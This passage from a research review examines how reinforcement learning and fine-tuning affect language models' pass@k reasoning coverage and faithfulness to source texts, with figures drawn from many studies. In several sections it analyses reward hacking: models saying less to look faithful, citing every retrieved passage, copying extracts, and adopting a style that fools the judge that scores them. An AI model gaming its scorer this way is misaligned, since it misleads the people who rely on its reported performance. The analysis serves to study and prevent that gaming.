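$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it does so.

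RLVR raised pass@1, but the starting models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the score at every $k$, so on this view SFT can add an ability that reinforcement learning cannot.

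One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a language-model judge to accept only answers with sound reasoning, and the RLVR model stayed ahead of its starting model at every $k$ up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand, and on one benchmark the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they examined. Guessing may matter on harder benchmarks, but it can't explain all of the starting models' success.

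Wen and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain the GRPO runs on HotpotQA. Suppose good reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $a$, and bad reasoning does so with probability $b$. If a share $q$ of the samples use good reasoning and the rewards have standard deviation $s$, the average advantage of a sample with good reasoning is approximately

$$\frac{(1 - q)(a - b)}{s}$$

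The same argument applies if "good reasoning" means reading the passage and "bad reasoning" means using memory. If the model already knows the answer, $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, so rewarding right answers gives it almost no incentive to read.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls overall but argue that training still produces real gains. Some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems became unsolvable. Most of the decline came after the fifth epoch. Over the next 15 epochs, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

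They then developed a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely solves. It matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but the only large improvement was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. These results are better evidence that RLVR need not narrow a model's abilities than that it expands them much.

This question is hard to settle with real models because nobody knows exactly what was in their pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by pretraining small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. GRPO raised pass@1 on problems of that length but left pass@128 unchanged. When the models were trained with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which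 they could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on longer problems as well. The models also needed some relevant pretraining. GRPO transferred the skill to a different kind of story problem when such problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

This explains much of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can extend an ability a little beyond what the model already does, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, likewise found that training on hard problems expanded what models could solve, though long training on them made the models forget easier ones. They also found that RLVR usually changed a model's internal representations very little, which fits the stable direction in Gupta and Gupta's DPO runs.

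The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned during SFT. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had been trained on two-part chains of calculations during SFT learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. When the SFT data contained no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could do each part separately. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after SFT mainly raised pass@1, but that the same training applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint also raised pass@32. The paper suggests this is because SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left less for reinforcement learning to discover.

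Gupta and Gupta's starting model could already follow a short passage by the pass@k standard, since it did so within eight attempts on 97.8% of test questions. Long summaries may be different because every claim in the summary has to be supported. Researchers could find out by sampling many summaries of each document from the SFT checkpoint and checking whether any is both complete and fully supported. If none is, a reward for fully supported summaries would have nothing to reinforce, and better examples or a reward for individual claims would be more promising.

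## Can later training reduce faithfulness, or raise only the score?

Later training mostly strengthens what a model already does, and models already add unsupported details. A reward that doesn't depend on the source can therefore make a model less faithful. A reward for faithfulness can raise the score without improving how the model uses its source, because the answers get shorter or closer to what the scorer accepts.

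### How a reward can favour unsupported claims

Suppose readers compare two answers about Passage A, and only one of them names the bridge's designers. Readers who don't check the passage will tend to prefer the fuller answer. Let the unsupported names gain 1 point with a reader who doesn't check and lose 3 points with one who does. If a share $q$ of readers check, adding the names earns

$$(1-q) - 3q = 1 - 4q$$

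on average, which is positive whenever fewer than a quarter of readers check. A reward model that learns from those readers' choices will favour the names too.

When only the correct final answer is rewarded, standard GRPO reinforces every claim that led up to it, including invented ones, because it gives every token of an answer the same advantage. In MedAgent-R1, GRPO for accuracy alone nearly doubled the rate of fabricated claims. Such a reward also encourages guessing. If a right answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while declining to answer gets 0.

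### What happened in InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT, are an early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then used PPO with a reward model trained on human rankings. People checked the models' outputs on tasks that supply a text, such as summarisation, and found that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of them and InstructGPT in 21%.

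That comparison counts any improvement from SFT as an effect of reinforcement learning. The paper's chart of results by stage shows a lower rate after SFT than after PPO, so reinforcement learning seems to have undone part of the improvement. People still preferred the final model's outputs overall.

The reward model had little chance to learn about faithfulness, because summarisation, questions about a supplied text and extraction together made up under 9% of the prompts used to produce its training data. Response length may also have contributed. In a separate toxicity test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model wrote very short or degenerate responses, and a short response contains fewer claims that could be invented.

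Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, compared with GPT-3. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage reduced these losses but did not remove them all. Gupta and Gupta's larger models also scored lower on HotpotQA after DPO. Training that improves one kind of answer can therefore weaken reading comprehension.

### More facts, and more false ones

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how each training stage affected factuality in *FLAME*. Their prompts contained no source, so the results bear on faithfulness only indirectly. They trained Llama 2 70B with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, then with DPO on pairs of answers that the SFT model had rated for how well they followed the instruction. They then asked for biographies of 183 people, checked each fact, and calculated FActScore, the percentage of facts that were correct, averaged over the biographies.

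| Training | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then factuality-aware DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Both stages made the biographies more detailed, but wrong facts made up about 70% of the net increase in facts at each stage. DPO's effect was less consistent than SFT's. It raised FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6 on a second set of factual requests and lowered it from 54.4 to 52.9 on a third. The 70% figure may not apply when the prompt includes a source, because some of the extra detail could come from that source.

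A smaller experiment in the paper shows more clearly how the choice of preference pairs affects DPO. Giving Llama 2 7B retrieved documents raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. The team then trained models to write biographies like these without the documents. SFT on the better biographies gave a score of 35.7. DPO that preferred them to the model's own unaided biographies reduced it to 23.5. When the team instead paired the best and worst of the model's unaided answers, DPO reached 41.6.

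The preferred biographies were more accurate, but they contained facts that could not be inferred from the prompt. Training on them taught the model to state such facts. Doctors' summaries caused the same problem in the clinical study. Even a completely true preferred answer therefore needs support from the text in the training prompt. SFT on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on those earlier facts fell by about 15 points.

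### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied what happens to a model's willingness to decline. They took competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make them unanswerable in one of five ways:

- deleting a necessary fact
- making a necessary fact vague
- adding an impossible condition
- asking about something the problem never mentions
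- deleting the question

In one original problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the solver must find it given that the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Without the starting number, the problem has no single answer. Given that version, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. There was no separate source document, but the error resembles an extrinsic hallucination because the model invented a detail missing from the supplied text.

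The team trained four models with PPO on answerable problems and measured how often they replied "I don't know" to unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply to 30% of 600 school-level word problems (UMWP) before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also gave it less often after training, and the largest relative drops exceeded 80%.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward the model for declining them. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and the model would solve it with probability $a$ if it were answerable. Declining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)a$, so declining pays when

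$$u > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

For $a = 0.5$, the threshold is one third. In ordinary training $u$ is always zero, so declining never pays. The table compares reinforcement learning without and with the unanswerable problems, in percent:

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K (school mathematics) | Accuracy, AMC 2023 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 81 | 1 / 94 | 90 / 88 | 55 / 47 |
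| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 90 / 85 | 57 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 4 | 16 / 35 | 80 / 80 | 57 / 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 / 79 | 1 / 70 | 83 / 79 | 15 / 12 |

The mixture worked well for the three larger models, though their scores fell by 2 to 5 points on easy problems and 3 to 8 on hard ones. The 1.5B model hardly learned to decline mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 1% share of unanswerable problems had little effect, and a 50% share lowered average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

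Shi and colleagues say that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, citing results on factual questions unlike anything in training. This evidence is weak because all the factual questions were unanswerable (for example, one asks where all aliens are located), and all the answerable tests were in mathematics. A model could therefore have scored 100% on the factual questions by declining them all, without lowering its other scores. The drop during ordinary training may also be slightly overstated, because only the exact reply "I don't know" counted as declining. A model that explained in other words what was missing would have counted as answering.

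The hallucination tax could help explain why reasoning models did badly on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard, but nobody has shown this. Declining an impossible mathematics problem is quite a different task from leaving unsupported details out of a summary.

### Following instructions and following the source

General instruction tuning can also undo earlier training in faithfulness. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B first on question answering and summarisation from supplied texts, then on general instructions, excluding examples with a source text. The second stage raised the model's score for following instructions, as rated by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74, but lowered its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55. ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so a team that relied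 on it would have missed the loss of faithfulness.

Longer answers were only part of the reason faithfulness dropped. The drop was substantial even among answers no longer than the reference, and larger among much longer ones.

Both of these stages were SFT, so the result shows that a later stage can erase faithfulness, not that reinforcement learning does. The team also trained in the reverse order, starting from Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA model already fine-tuned on conversations:

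| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness: summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness: short extracted answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Source-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Source-based tasks and general instructions, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| The mixture, then 8,000 top-rated answers | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| The mixture, then 2,000 more strictly selected answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

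Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and instruction following, but mixing the training data for both removed most of it. Compared with training on source-based tasks alone, mixing lowered faithfulness by at most 0.02 and recovered 0.26 of the 0.30 lost in instruction following. The models seem mainly to have forgotten whichever skill the latest data left out, so it makes sense to include source-based examples in every stage of training.

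The last two rows show results from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which automatic judges choose the best of the mixed model's own answers for training. For source-based prompts, answers are chosen by task performance plus twice the faithfulness score. The smaller training set was selected from more samples per prompt, and training on it gave better summaries and full-sentence answers with a quarter as many examples. But the judges that chose the training answers also produced the scores in the table.

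### Ten claims or three

A model can also become more faithful by saying less. Suppose a document contains ten key facts, and a model makes ten claims about it. Eight of the claims are supported, each covering a different key fact, and two are not. After training, the model makes three claims, all supported. The table adds a third answer, which keeps the eight supported claims and drops only the two unsupported ones. F1 combines the share of claims that are supported with the share of key facts covered.

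| Answer | Supported / unsupported claims | Claims supported (%) | Key facts covered (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 / 2 | 80 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Shortened | 3 / 0 | 100 | 30 | 0.46 |
| Corrected | 8 / 0 | 100 | 80 | 0.89 |

The shortened answer has the same percentage of supported claims as the corrected one, and 20 points more than the original. Some rewards check only whether every claim is supported, so they would also score the shortened answer above the original. But the shortened answer omits five of the eight facts that the original got right.

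Whether training favours the shortened answer depends on the penalty. Let each supported claim earn 1 point and each unsupported claim cost $\lambda$ points. The original answer earns $8 - 2\lambda$ and the shortened one earns 3, so the shortened one wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. The corrected answer earns 8 and always wins, but to write it the model must be able to tell which two claims are bad. If it can't, each claim has an 80% chance of being supported and earns

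$$0.8 - 0.2\lambda$$

on average. With $\lambda$ below 4, the model does best to keep making claims, errors included. Above 4, it does best to say nothing. A harsher penalty alone therefore can't teach a model to separate good claims from bad ones.

Real training runs show the same effect. MiMo-7B's long answers lost more than half of their claims when the reward required full support. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in image descriptions, where the image takes the place of a source text. Detailed descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B contained 41.6 facts on average. Training against hallucination reduced this to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both methods made the descriptions more faithful, but they also lowered a score that combines accuracy with coverage. On one benchmark, it fell from 73.2 to 66.5 with GRPO and 51.8 with DAPO.

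### Rewarding information as well as support

Rewarding the combined score alone did not solve the problem. When Long and colleagues rewarded whole descriptions for their combined score, coverage increased, but the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose to 17%. When they penalised only hallucinations, that share fell to 4%, but coverage also fell sharply.

They give two reasons why descriptions shrink. First, GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole description, so an invented object can make the correct parts less likely too. Second, the labels were incomplete. A standard image dataset might list the dog and the sofa but not the lamp, so correctly mentioning the lamp gets no reward. The team therefore recorded whether each of 160 kinds of object was present in each of 5,000 images. This nearly doubled the number of correctly mentioned objects that could be rewarded, from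 2.3 to 4.4 per description.

Their method, SCAPO, then scores each part of a sentence separately. A part that mentions any absent object gets a penalty. A part with no checkable object gets a small penalty, which discourages vague filler. Any other part gets a reward for objects mentioned for the first time and a smaller one for repeats. For example, if an image shows a dog and a sofa but no cat, and the model writes "A dog lies on a sofa, beside a cat, in a cosy room", training makes the first part more likely, the second less likely and the third slightly less likely. The error about the cat no longer lowers the score of the part that correctly mentions the dog.

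On the team's more complete labels, coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6% and hallucinated objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. With the same method but the old labels, coverage reached only 52.0%, so the labels mattered a lot. On another benchmark, AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while hallucinations barely changed (4.9% to 4.8%). The main benefit was therefore more information at a similar or slightly lower error rate.

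Applying this to documents would be harder because, while an object is either in an image or not, a report can support a huge number of claims, many of them only by inference. A list of key facts for each document is a workable substitute, though people or a strong model would have to write it.

Lin and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for text. They trained on two sets of preference pairs, one for following instructions and one for factual accuracy, and used the factual pairs only for requests that call for facts. They also discarded factual pairs whose two answers differed a lot in how well they followed the instruction. When they combined this with SFT on the model's own answers to factual requests, the model gave 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong facts per biography, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 after the standard stages. Chat quality stayed about the same. DPO on factual pairs alone produced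 fewer wrong facts (23.9), but also fewer correct ones (19.8) and worse chat answers.

### Copying, extra citations and familiar scorers

*Dancing in Chains* rewards copying directly, because it scores a short answer 1 if it appears word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. Asked when the Forth Bridge opened, a model using Passage A would score 1 for the wrong answer "the Firth of Forth" and 0 for the correct answer "in March of 1890". The rise from 0.10 to 0.92 after training therefore partly reflects the model learning to answer with an extract instead of a sentence. The instructions did ask for an extract, but giving one only shows that the model is following the format, and copying the wrong words could raise the score just as much. CANOE's proxy reward for longer answers has a similar weakness.

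Extra citations can inflate a score in another way. Many measures accept a claim if at least one cited passage supports it. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 5% of the time for each passage it checks. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ citations passes is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 5% for one citation, 23% for five and 40% for ten. A model can therefore raise its score by citing everything it retrieved. MedAgent-R1's penalty for searching too often limits this only indirectly, since the model can still cite all the passages it has. Citation precision addresses it directly, because every useless citation lowers it.

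Training and testing with the same scorer is a more general problem. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are faithful, and a judge accepts 90% of faithful answers and 20% of unfaithful ones. The reported rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.62$$

Now suppose training teaches the model a confident style with many quotations, and the judge accepts 70% of the unfaithful answers written that way. The reported rate rises to 82%, even though the number of faithful answers hasn't changed. A second judge unaffected by the style would still report 62%.

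Testing on new documents doesn't solve this problem, because a style that fools the judge on familiar documents will probably fool it on new ones. Wu and colleagues tested on three datasets left out of training, which guards against memorising particular documents, but they acknowledge this limitation. EvidenceRL reported much smaller gains with a second classifier than with the one that had supplied the reward. That comparison is more informative than additional test sets scored by the original judge. Even a second classifier may share the first one's errors if both learned from similar data, so some human checking is still necessary.

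### When the source is wrong

A model can also use its source exactly as its developers intended and still mislead the reader. Suppose a source is right about a fact with probability $s$ and the model's memory is right with probability $m$. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, the probability that the source is right when the two disagree is

$$\frac{s(1-m)}{1-sm}$$

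| Source | Source right overall | Memory right overall | Source right when they disagree | Memory right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-maintained handbook | 95% | 80% | 79% | 17% |
| An unreliable web page | 70% | 90% | 19% | 73% |

In the remaining cases, both are wrong. If the aim is a true answer, the model should follow the source only when $s$ is greater than $m$. Most conflict training instead treats the passage as always right. The model learns to follow the handbook, which it should, but also the web page, which it shouldn't, and the conflict test will count both as correct. In experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues, training on relevant documents similarly lowered accuracy when the test documents pointed to a wrong answer.

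InstructGPT similarly accepted false premises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain leave its altered state. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

Someone summarising a contract, a witness statement or a novel needs to report what the text says, even if it is mistaken. But a patient who asks how many tablets to take needs the correct dose, and if the supplied leaflet contains a misprint, a faithful answer could be dangerous.

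A good answer can often give both versions. If Passage A misprinted the year as 1895, a model could reply that the passage gives 1895 but that the bridge opened in 1890. A strict faithfulness scorer would count only the first claim as supported and give the answer 50%. An answer that only repeated 1895 would get 100%, so training on that score would teach the model to leave out the correct year. One solution is to score claims about the source separately from claims that the model clearly labels as outside knowledge, and to check the outside claims for factuality. The training data would also need cases where there is reason to doubt the source, with cues such as its date or origin, so that the model could learn when to add a warning.
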